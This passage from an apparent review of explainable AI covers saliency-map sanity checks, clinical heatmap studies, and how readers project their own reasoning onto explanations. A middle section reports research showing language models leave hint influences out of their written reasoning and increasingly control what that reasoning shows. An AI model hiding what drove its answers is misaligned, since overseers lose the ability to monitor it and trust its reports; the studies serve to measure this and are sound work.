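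A row of six pixels is enough to show this. The first three have brightness 1, the last three have brightness 3, and the filter has the arbitrary weights 2, −4 and 1. In an even area of brightness 1 the filter gives 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, and in an even area of brightness 3 it gives −3. Both are negative, so the units there are off and the gradient is zero. The unit centred on the third pixel covers brightnesses 1, 1 and 3, so it gives 2 − 4 + 3 = 1 and switches on. Only the three pixels beneath that unit have a non-zero gradient, and they straddle the boundary between dark and light, so the map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing. Other random weights would give different gradient values, but usually in the same place.

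Multiplying the gradient by the image strengthens the effect, because the image itself remains visible in the result. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the result. They also cite a theoretical analysis in which Weili Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input.

Researchers have compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a classical program that outlines sharp changes in a picture without using a classifier. The two looked strikingly similar. In a photograph with a clear object on a plain background, most of the sharp edges belong to the object, so the detector outlines the region a person would call relevant.

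Skin lesions are an especially misleading case. Doctors check a suspicious mole by the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour heterogeneity, a diameter above 6 millimetres, and evolution over time. An irregular border is an edge, and patches of different colour have edges between them. An edge detector would therefore mark two of these features in a photograph of a melanoma, and its output would look expert. But it would also outline a harmless mole, and its output would be the same whether the classifier had called the lesion malignant or benign.

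Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, measured this kind of match. Two dermatologists graded 100 melanomas for asymmetry, border and colour on a scale from 0 to 2, then graded heatmaps of the same lesions by similar criteria. Grad-CAM heatmaps at least partly agreed with the clinical grades in 93.6% of comparisons, and heatmaps from the worst of the five methods did so in 84.6%. The paper concludes that clinical features and heatmaps agree significantly.

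Much of that agreement could have arisen without the classifier. A separate network had already cut each lesion out of its background, so the heatmap could highlight little else. The dermatologists graded each map for asymmetry by dividing it into quarters and comparing their shapes and colours, as they had done with the lesion. But colours on a heatmap represent attribution, not pigment, and a patchy map of almost any lesion would count as asymmetric. Since melanomas are usually asymmetric too, the two grades would often match by chance. Interpreting the 93.6% would require knowing how well the grades agree when the maps are swapped between lesions or come from an untrained network.

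### Disputes about the randomisation tests

The tests became influential, and other researchers soon argued that they were unfair to some methods. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients in *A Note About*, their reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group. About 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. When the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives these pixels an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network does. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if their other values are random. Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels and found that the correlation between absolute values fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. They found the same correlation, 0.42, between maps made by multiplying the digit by random numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to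 zero.

Integrated gradients responds to the model's weights. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy, and that people look at the pictures, not the numbers. Their defence is therefore little help to someone looking at an ordinary heatmap that doesn't show whether each attribution is positive or negative.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that methods failed the original tests because of the images used. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a correct map of a trained network should mark the digit, but a map of a random network may well mark it too, so the two maps will look alike even if the method is sound. To test this, they built pictures with more than one object. In one set, a photograph from one group of classes (such as an espresso) sat beside a photograph from another (such as a baboon),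 and the label depended only on the first group. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, marked only the espresso when the network was trained for the task and marked both halves when it was not.

This shows that guided backpropagation does not ignore the model altogether. It also shows that the method's maps are least informative for pictures with a single centred object, such as most close-ups of skin lesions.

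In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of pure noise gets nearly the best possible score in these tests, because two noise maps have nothing in common. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the tests may come from being noisy. They also showed that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map will leave it blank before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, the label scores can also stay strongly correlated with the original scores after one of the skipped layers is randomised.

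They also compared the methods by blurring the 30 patches that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on this test. So a method can look insensitive to the weights and still find patches that matter to the output, perhaps because photograph classifiers often depend on the object that the method outlines.

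Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should serve only as a yes-or-no check and should not rank the methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One of their revisions averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that a method gains less from noise. Another makes the whole network random at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

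score = (disorder after − disorder before) / disorder before

Disorder here means the entropy of the attribution values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many levels. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that Adebayo and colleagues had preferred. All the methods showed some sensitivity to the weights, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, Grad-CAM and two other methods ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. The revised tests were more reliable than the original but still far from perfectly reliable, so any ranking of heatmap methods is doubtful.

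The critics Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all accept that an explanation should depend on the model. Their criticisms mostly weaken what passing the test can prove. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new kind of network, reports that its maps change when the weights are random, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". But maps of pure noise would also have changed. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, describes a complementary test by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, who shift the brightness of the input and adjust the network so that its calculations and output stay the same. The explanation should then stay the same, and any change counts against it.

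### The right place for an unknown reason

A heatmap can accurately mark the pixels that affected a model's output without showing what about those pixels mattered. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) point this out in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, using the example of a chest X-ray that a classifier has labelled as pneumonia. The hottest part of the map covers an area of lung that contains a cloudy patch, the border of the heart, and textures that may come from the way the machine took the picture. The classifier may have used one or more of these, and the map would look the same.

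A patch of lung highlighted by a heatmap has a density, a texture and a shape, and may also contain a wire or a scanner artefact. A higher-resolution heatmap would separate a wire from the tissue beside it, but not the tissue's density from its texture, because both belong to the same pixels. The reader has to choose which feature explains the model's decision, and is likely to choose the one a doctor would use.

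In the *PulmoX-Net* review of 100 chest heatmaps, clinicians judged that 95 corresponded at least partly to the expected abnormality and that 9 showed attention to visible artefacts. These add up to 104, so at least four maps must have fitted both descriptions. Someone looking at one of those maps could have concluded either that the model had used the abnormality or that it had relied on an artefact.

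In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues tested whether specialists agree on what a marked area contains. They made heatmaps of 20 lung scans by covering small blocks in turn, then asked 36 radiologists to describe the marked areas in their usual vocabulary. The radiologists agreed on the main label, such as "vessel" or "nodule", for only five of the 41 distinct areas they described.

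The criterion for agreement must have been strict, because elsewhere the paper reports average agreement rates between 50% and 72%. Radiologists also disagree about scans when no AI is involved, and the study did not measure that disagreement for comparison. It still shows that people reading a heatmap of a scan can disagree about what they are looking at.

The study's false alarms are more worrying. The model had called three harmless cases malignant, and most of the radiologists labelled the marked areas in those cases as nodules. They also used words that suggest cancer, such as "spiculated" (having spikes) and "lobulated", more often for these areas than for areas in harmless cases that the model had judged correctly. The areas marked by the heatmap did look suspicious, and the radiologists had no grounds in it for overruling the model. There were only three such cases, but an explanation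 would have been most useful in cases of this kind.

Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. A heatmap that misses the disease may misrepresent a good classifier or accurately represent a bad one, and we can't tell which from a comparison with radiologists.

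Heatmaps give stronger grounds for doubting a model than for trusting it. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, notes that colour on a tissue fold or a scanner artefact may reveal that a model has learned a spurious correlation. A fold has no legitimate bearing on cancer, so most explanations of such a map involve a flaw in the model. Colour on tumour cells has many possible explanations, and some of them also involve a flaw, such as the model relying on how intensely those cells are stained.

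Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on thorough validation of a model's performance rather than on explanations of individual decisions. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of these systems. Both can be right, because validation on past patients may miss a shortcut the model has learned that fails at another hospital, and a heatmap may or may not reveal it.

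### When methods disagree about the same prediction

A user who distrusts one explanation can ask for another, but the two often differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists about what counts as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, sign agreement, counts a shared feature only if both explanations agree on whether it raised or lowered the output.

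Suppose LIME explains a refused loan by income, debt and age, and SHAP explains it by income, postcode and age. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. If age counts against the applicant in LIME's explanation but in her favour in SHAP's, sign agreement is only 1/3. A bank that had to justify the refusal could give her either explanation.

Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed. They define contribution differently, as single covering and SHAP did for the invented dog in snow, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them was wrong. But few readers of an explanation know which definition it uses, and people who ask why a model made a decision seldom have one of these definitions in mind.

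The researchers also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. They mostly used ad hoc rules. Some preferred the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, some preferred the method they thought suited tabular data, and others preferred the explanation that matched their intuition.

Choosing by intuition is particularly harmful because, when methods disagree, it favours the explanation that seems to confirm what the developer already believed. Suppose a developer makes six heatmaps, each with a different method, and one of the methods tends to trace outlines. If the developer keeps the map that falls on the lesion, it will look right even if the classifier ignores the lesion. In the earlier example, choosing afterwards pushes the 90% closer to 100%. The dermatologists in Giavina-Bianchi's study also ranked the five methods by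 preference, and put Grad-CAM and a variant of it first. That ranking may help a designer who wants maps that doctors like, but it isn't evidence about which map best reflects the classifier.

### Written reasons with the cause left out

A language model's written reasoning can name a feature as well as a place, but it can also leave out what influenced the answer and still read well. Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a question, asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and looking for cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint very probably influenced the output, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it.

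In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to write out their steps, and biased them either by making (A) the correct answer in every worked example or by having the user suggest an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

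One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model explained that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered yes. When the order of the answers biased it towards "implausible", it wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf, and answered no. Both explanations argue from claims about sport. A reader who saw only the second might correct the model's knowledge of football, and would not suspect that the order of the answers had influenced the response.

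Later models were trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both rates were higher than those of older models. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Further training that rewarded correct answers made disclosure more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

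These percentages measure how often a model admits to one planted influence, not how much of its reasoning is false. A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it is much harder for a model to keep its real reasoning out of the text when it can't do the task without written steps. On this view, written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to get the answer than when the model could have answered anyway and writes a justification.

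In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also judged that other methods of oversight cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Visible reasoning is therefore still worth reading, particularly for admissions of something improper, which a model has little reason to invent. A sensible argument with no such admission is much weaker evidence, because a model that followed a hint can also give a sensible argument.

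## How readers project their own reasoning onto the model

Readers often fill the gaps in an explanation with their own reasoning. A doctor, for example, may assume that a classifier uses a shadow on a lung the same way she does. Psychologists have long studied such projection between people. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the idea into a formula that predicts what people will conclude from a particular heatmap.

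### A formula for reading a heatmap

The formula describes someone who sees a photograph with a heatmap and has to predict which of two labels a classifier gave it. On Yang and colleagues' account, she starts by expecting the classifier to choose the label she would choose. She also has in mind the heatmap she would draw to justify each label. She compares the actual heatmap with these two and shifts her belief towards the label whose heatmap it resembles more.

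Her belief changes by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The prior is the probability she gives a label before seeing the heatmap, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The symbol ∝ means that the products for the two labels still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. The likelihood measures how well the heatmap fits what she would expect for that label:

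likelihood = λ · exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

similarity = Σ eᵢdᵢ / (√Σeᵢ² × √Σdᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the heatmap shown, and dᵢ is its brightness in the one she would have drawn. This measure, called cosine similarity, is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two that do not overlap. If one map marks regions A and B, the other marks B and C, and all the regions are equally large and bright, the similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5.

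The number λ sets how fast the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike, and is the only number Yang and colleagues adjusted to fit people's answers. They took the exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's readiness to treat a new thing like a familiar one falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

For one of the photographs in the study, the choice was between "toaster" and "quill", a feather pen. Using invented numbers, suppose the reader thinks "toaster" is 70% likely before she sees the heatmap, λ is 5, and the heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill.

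| Label | Prior | Similarity | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5 · exp(−3.5) = 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.16 |
| Quill | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 · exp(−1) = 1.839 | 0.552 | 0.84 |

She has changed her mind because of the heatmap. Her update depends only on the difference between the two similarities, which is 0.5 here, so the odds of "quill" are multiplied by exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12. A reader with a λ of 1 would give the heatmap less weight and raise the probability of "quill" only from 0.30 to 0.41.

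Now suppose the colour falls on an empty corner of the photograph, and the heatmap has a similarity of 0.1 to each expected map. Both likelihoods are then 0.056, so they cancel, and she still thinks "toaster" is 70% likely. The formula therefore implies that a map resembling neither expected explanation does not change the reader's belief, though Yang and colleagues did not report this as a finding.

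A person who sees the coloured corner might suspect that the model used a shortcut or that the heatmap is faulty. The formula can't represent either suspicion, because it only divides belief between two labels. But if people do read heatmaps roughly as the formula describes, a bizarre heatmap may hardly affect what they expect the model to do, even though it ought to worry them.

### How well the formula fits

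Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 89 photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 wrongly. For each photograph, participants chose between the true label and a false one. If the classifier had been wrong, the false label was its answer. Forty-one people saw only the photographs, and 46 also saw heatmaps. To make each heatmap, the researchers covered the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier more confident in its answer.

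Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for the true label or for the false one. The priors came from the answers of people who saw no heatmaps, and the expected maps were averages of the drawings.

Without heatmaps, people expected the classifier to give the true label in 73% of trials. Their predictions were therefore more accurate when the classifier was right than when it was wrong.

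| Classifier's answer | Predicted correctly without heatmaps | Predicted correctly with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |
| Wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |

The heatmaps helped people foresee the classifier's mistakes, but people still predicted these slightly less accurately than a coin toss would have. The effect also varied a lot between photographs. On 33 of the 89, people predicted the classifier's answer less accurately with the heatmap than without it.

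The overall benefit depends on how often the classifier is wrong. In this study it was wrong two-thirds of the time, so anything that made people more doubtful would tend to improve their score. If the rates in the table held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, people would predict its answers correctly 80.7% of the time without heatmaps and 79.4% of the time with them.

The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how accurately people predicted the classifier's output for each photograph. Some of this must come from the prior, because people who strongly expect a label will often still expect it after seeing a heatmap. Yang and colleagues compared the formula with a version that kept the prior and ignored the heatmap. On photographs left out of the fitting, the full formula's mean squared error was lower by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The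 full formula was also more accurate than a version that added up the differences between the two maps at each pixel. People's answers therefore depended on the heatmap roughly as the theory predicts, though the improvement was modest.

The study is weaker evidence about how any individual reader reasons. Different people supplied the priors, the drawings and the final judgements, so the formula describes an average reader. The study can't show that someone who would draw an unusual map also reads heatmaps in an unusual way, as we would expect if readers compare heatmaps with the maps they would draw themselves. The drawing instructions also differed. People enclosed the object for the true label, but for the false label they enclosed the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to, so they were already guessing about the classifier instead of giving their own reasons.

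### Projection or faith in the machine

People might expect a classifier to be right because they project their own judgement onto it, or because they have heard that AI is good at recognising pictures. Either would produce a figure close to the 73%.

Yang, Vong and colleagues ran a larger experiment of the same kind, with 631 people, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). They compared participants with an imaginary reader who knows every true label and assumes that the classifier will choose the same labels she would. She would predict all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes. Participants who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the correct answers and 33% of the mistakes. Those who saw heatmaps and helpful example images predicted 79% of the correct answers and 44% of the mistakes.

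Seven other people rated how easily they could tell each pair of labels apart. When the pair was familiar, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of projection, with people expecting the classifier to succeed where they would themselves. But someone with complete faith in AI would produce the same pattern. She would expect the classifier to be right every time, yet wouldn't know which label to predict if she couldn't tell a Norwich terrier from a border terrier.

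Questions without a right answer avoid this problem. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take and how much to share with others. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants' predictions also followed their own choices, so people who chose differently expected different choices from the same model. A general belief that AI is usually right can't easily explain these differences.

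He and colleagues separate the two tendencies in a simple model:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A person who doesn't project has ρ = 0 and r = 1, and predicts the AI's choice exactly. A higher ρ means she projects more of her own preferences onto the AI, and a lower r means she treats it as more like an average human than it is.

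In an invented example, people invest 50 dollars out of 100 on average and the AI invests 20. If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.4, someone who would invest 80 predicts that the AI will invest 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.4 × (20 − 50) = 53. Someone who would invest 20 predicts 23. The cautious investor's prediction is closer because she happens to resemble the AI, not because she understands it better. A doctor who predicts a classifier accurately on ordinary cases may also just resemble it, and the cases where she and the classifier disagree would show whether she understands it.

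He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI projected less or predicted more accurately. People projected onto GPT-4o about as strongly as they projected onto other people, which fits the view that they start by treating a model as another mind like their own. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer models' choices may be closer to what people expect, but that alone would not remove the differences between people's predictions of the same answer. Because the participants saw no explanations, the experiment supports only the starting point of the 2022 theory and doesn't test how people compare one heatmap with another.

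### Projection can help

Projection does not always mislead readers. In an example from the 2021 paper, the classifier labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The heatmap gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building, and a person could take this as a hint that the classifier had made a mistake. To do so, she has to use her own idea of what a flagpole looks like and assume that the classifier responds to something similar. In this experiment, heatmaps also weakened the link between familiarity and people's predictions, as one would expect if the heatmaps made people less inclined to assume that the classifier shared their view.

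The hint works because a weathervane on a roof looks a little like a flagpole. If the classifier had instead learned that flagpoles appear in photographs with a certain shade of sky, a heatmap highlighting the sky would not match anyone's idea of a flagpole, and the reader would probably still expect "barn".

Readers also need some view of their own to project. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) deliberately chose topics that most people know little about. They asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting an AI's outputs from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol and pH, and showed them the AI's actual output after each attempt. Students who saw bars for and against each label all learned to add the bars up, usually looking only at the largest. This method works well and doesn't require any prior view of the topic.

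Students who saw only each attribute's importance, not its direction, responded in more varied ways. Some looked for an earlier wine with similar values on the most important attributes. Others made rules from the importance scores, such as choosing one label whenever "vinegar taint" was more important than alcohol, and ignored how much of either the wine contained. Some became confused and stopped using the explanation, including one who had noticed that predictions based on the importance scores were sometimes wrong.

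Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a model of the reader that also uses an exponential measure of similarity. Their reader compares a new case with cases she remembers, giving older ones less weight. The reader in the 2022 theory instead compares a heatmap with the one she would have drawn. The two accounts probably describe different situations. Someone who has no view about wine and gets regular feedback can learn from examples what the AI tends to output. A radiologist reading an X-ray has strong views and may never learn what the classifier would have done with a slightly different image. She seems more likely to project her own reasoning onto the model, though neither study tested radiologists.

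### Misreading highlights in plain view

These accounts assume that people see an explanation accurately before they interpret it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with about the simplest explanation possible, a sentence in which each word is shaded a stronger red the more it mattered to the model.

In one study, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews, believing that a model was judging whether each review was positive or negative. For one word in each sentence, they answered "How important (1-7) do you think the word [...] was to the model?", which produced 7,500 ratings. The words were highlighted in red, but the strength of the red was random and had no connection with what the words meant. If participants rated "horrible" above "room" when both had the same highlight,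 the difference had to come from the participants.

There is no correct importance rating for a given shade of red, so Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the ratings changed with each property of the word, the sentence and the highlight. The model allowed for some participants giving higher ratings in general. The strength of the highlight had by far the largest effect, so people broadly understood the display, but other properties also influenced them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, then fell. Words in long sentences received lower ratings than equally red words in short sentences. Participants also rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings as more important than neutral ones.

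The same researchers then ran the experiment in German, where 25 people gave 3,750 ratings for a model that supposedly checked facts. A third experiment, with 60 participants, used English reviews again, this time with real attributions from integrated gradients. A follow-up paper, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), used sentences from Wikipedia, with random highlights for 64 people and SHAP values for 36.

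| Did it affect the ratings? | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the highlight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rank of the highlight within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
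| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | Narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063) | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the effect of word length appeared in every experiment, and it probably has little to do with projection. A long word has a larger red background than a short one, and people seem to respond to the amount of red as well as its strength. The effect of sentence length seemed reliable after two experiments but did not appear in the next three.

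Jacovi and colleagues also found that the highlights on neighbouring words influence how important people rate a word. When the highlights were random, a moderately red "York" tended to seem more important after a strongly red "New", while a word tended to seem less important beside a redder word that was unrelated to it. With SHAP values, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right instead of the left. People evidently don't read each highlight separately, but exactly how they combine them remains uncertain.

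### The red full stop

The effect of sentiment is the most relevant to projection. A person deciding whether a review is positive would look for words like "horrible" and "amazing", and the participants thought the model had relied on such words more than the highlights showed. Schuff and colleagues interpret this as substitution, because the ratings shifted towards what would have mattered to the participants themselves.

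One participant's comment shows how this can happen. The participant had to rate the importance of the full stop in the sentence "Room was amazing.", where the full stop had a red background. They could not see why it would be important, so they chose 3 out of 7, "even though the AI coded it as red color". The red background already showed how important the full stop was to the model. The participant instead considered whether a full stop ought to matter when someone judges a review, and gave a rating that looks like a compromise between the display and their own judgement.

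Other comments show people doing the opposite and relying on the highlighting over their own judgement. One participant thought that the only word in a one-word review ought to be important, but rated it 2 because its highlight was so pale. Another saw a strong highlight on "it" in the phrase "took care of it", thought the word meant nothing outside the phrase, and concluded that the AI must be judging the word in isolation. This participant rated it 7, having learned from the display that the model did not process text as a person would.

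The statistical evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence about word length. Sentiment had a significant effect in one of the two experiments that tested it and narrowly missed significance in the other. The German experiment adds some indirect support, because people gave higher ratings to numbers and to time expressions such as "today", which a human fact-checker would want to verify. They also wrote comments that mixed their own opinion with the importance shown. A railway study, which also tested explanations that point at irrelevant regions, suggests substitution as well.

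Discounting odd highlights, such as a full stop marked in red, makes a model's shortcuts harder to find. LIME's highlights on words such as "Posting" exposed the shortcut in the newsgroup classifier, but they would have been a weaker warning to a reader who discounts every absurd highlight. Discounting odd highlights could still be reasonable, because post hoc explanations are sometimes unfaithful, and a person who doubts the method has grounds to trust a sensible highlight more.

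Substitution could also strengthen the effect of the reader's expectations in the 2022 theory, whose formula compares the map she expected with the map shown. If she perceives absurd highlights as weaker than they are, she compares her expectation with a map she has already adjusted to fit it. Nobody has tested the two effects together, and the evidence for one comes from photographs and for the other from text.

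### Changing the display

Some of these distortions come from the display, and a different display may remove them. Schuff and colleagues tried two alternatives in the experiment with integrated gradients. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlights, 50 with a bar above each word and 50 with corrected colours.

Bars are equally wide for long and short words, and they have a visible top and bottom, so readers can see how close a score is to the maximum. They completely removed the effect of word length, but the effect of a highlight's rank within the sentence remained, although the researchers had expected bars to remove it too. The estimated effect of sentiment was about as strong as with ordinary highlights, and again just missed significance (p = 0.051).

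The colour correction used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. It made overrated words paler and underrated words redder in small steps, until the model predicted that people would perceive each word's highlight as they would perceive the original highlight on a neutral word. The researchers calculated that this would remove between 76% and 100% of the bias in the paper's example sentences.

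The correction did not fully work with real readers. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and the sentiment of a word had a significant effect. Schuff and colleagues report that the correction stopped ratings from changing over the course of the experiment, but that change was not significant with ordinary highlights in this experiment either. Corrected colours also no longer show the attributions themselves, which is a drawback for anybody who wants to check them. Bars seem the better choice on this evidence because they deal with the one distortion that appeared in every experiment and leave the scores unchanged.

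Neither display is likely to stop readers from substituting their own reasoning for the model's. Even when a bar above a full stop shows exactly how much the full stop mattered to the model, a reader can still think it shouldn't matter. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such biases differ from person to person, and that a correction would have to adapt to each reader.

How a saliency map is drawn over a photograph also affects how people read it. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed Grad-CAM maps to 90 people. A third saw heatmaps, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that either showed or hid each part of the picture. For each photograph, participants looked at nine versions of the same map, each showing a different amount of it, and selected all the versions that captured the object well.

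When a map overlapped the object only slightly, showing it as a heatmap, contour or mask made little difference to whether people accepted it. As the overlap grew, people accepted heatmaps and contours more readily than masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions, and one who saw masks accepted three. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the participant who saw heatmaps ignored the dimmer colour around the bear, and forgave the dark gap across its waist. The shading in a heatmap, which masks lack, gives readers more information but also more freedom to decide which parts count.

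Changing the display doesn't always change what people conclude about a model. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, some people saw coloured heatmaps and others saw photographs with the unimportant parts blurred, with no significant difference between the two groups. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a map fitted an object, which is a judgement about plausibility.

Their participants were also more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the edges of the object, and 2.4 when the map covered only part of the object. Some of this may be due to the settings, since a stricter setting can trim a map that is too large. But if people do prefer maps that spill over, cosine similarity doesn't quite capture how they compare maps, because it can give both kinds of error the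 same score. An evenly coloured map that covers the whole object and an equal area of background has a similarity of 0.71 to a map of the object alone, as does one that covers exactly half of the object.

Readers who prefer heatmaps that highlight a large area would more easily overlook a shortcut next to the object. In the invented example of the dog in the snow, the classifier depended mostly on the snow. If a coarse heatmap covered both the dog and the surrounding snow, a reader who expected the classifier to rely on the dog could mistake the colour on the snow for a blurred edge.

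## How prior beliefs steer what people take from an explanation

Researchers use the term confirmation bias for several habits that can occur separately. Suppose a doctor believes that a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. She may rate a classifier's heatmap highly because it marks the shadow, as she would have done. She may learn more from explanations that support her beliefs about pneumonia than from ones that contradict them. Or she may look closely at the heatmap only when the classifier disagrees with her diagnosis. Researchers have tested each habit, and not all of them are mistakes.

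### Preferring the explanation one would have given

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared people's own highlighting with machine-generated saliency maps. They asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either in writing or by highlighting words in the passage. They then made saliency maps for a language model, BERT, answering the same kind of question. The maps were made with integrated gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The words people highlighted and the words marked in the maps overlapped by only about 21%.

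Another 136 people each judged the answers to eight questions, half of which were answered wrongly. Each participant saw one kind of explanation or none, and the researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI. On a five-point helpfulness scale, highlights made by humans scored 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients. Participants also rated the human highlights higher for quality, but only when the answer was correct.

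Pafla and colleagues suggest that readers compare a map with the words they would have highlighted themselves, a tendency they call "explanation confirmation bias". They admit that they did the same when they reviewed the machine's maps before the experiment. They liked the maps that marked the words they would have marked, and were "disappointed and frustrated" by the others. They also showed participants only the 15 highest-scoring words in each map, partly to make the maps look more human. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) warns that analysts reading a model's rules may similarly pick out the ones that support a hypothesis they already had. A developer who selects explanations in this way introduces the bias before any user sees them.

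The experiment is weaker evidence about the participants than about the researchers. Nobody asked the participants which words they would have highlighted, so the match with their expectations is inferred. Participants also found a map that marked only the answer about as helpful as people's highlights. Both show where to check the answer, while the machine's maps spread colour across the passage, so participants may have preferred the maps that saved them effort.

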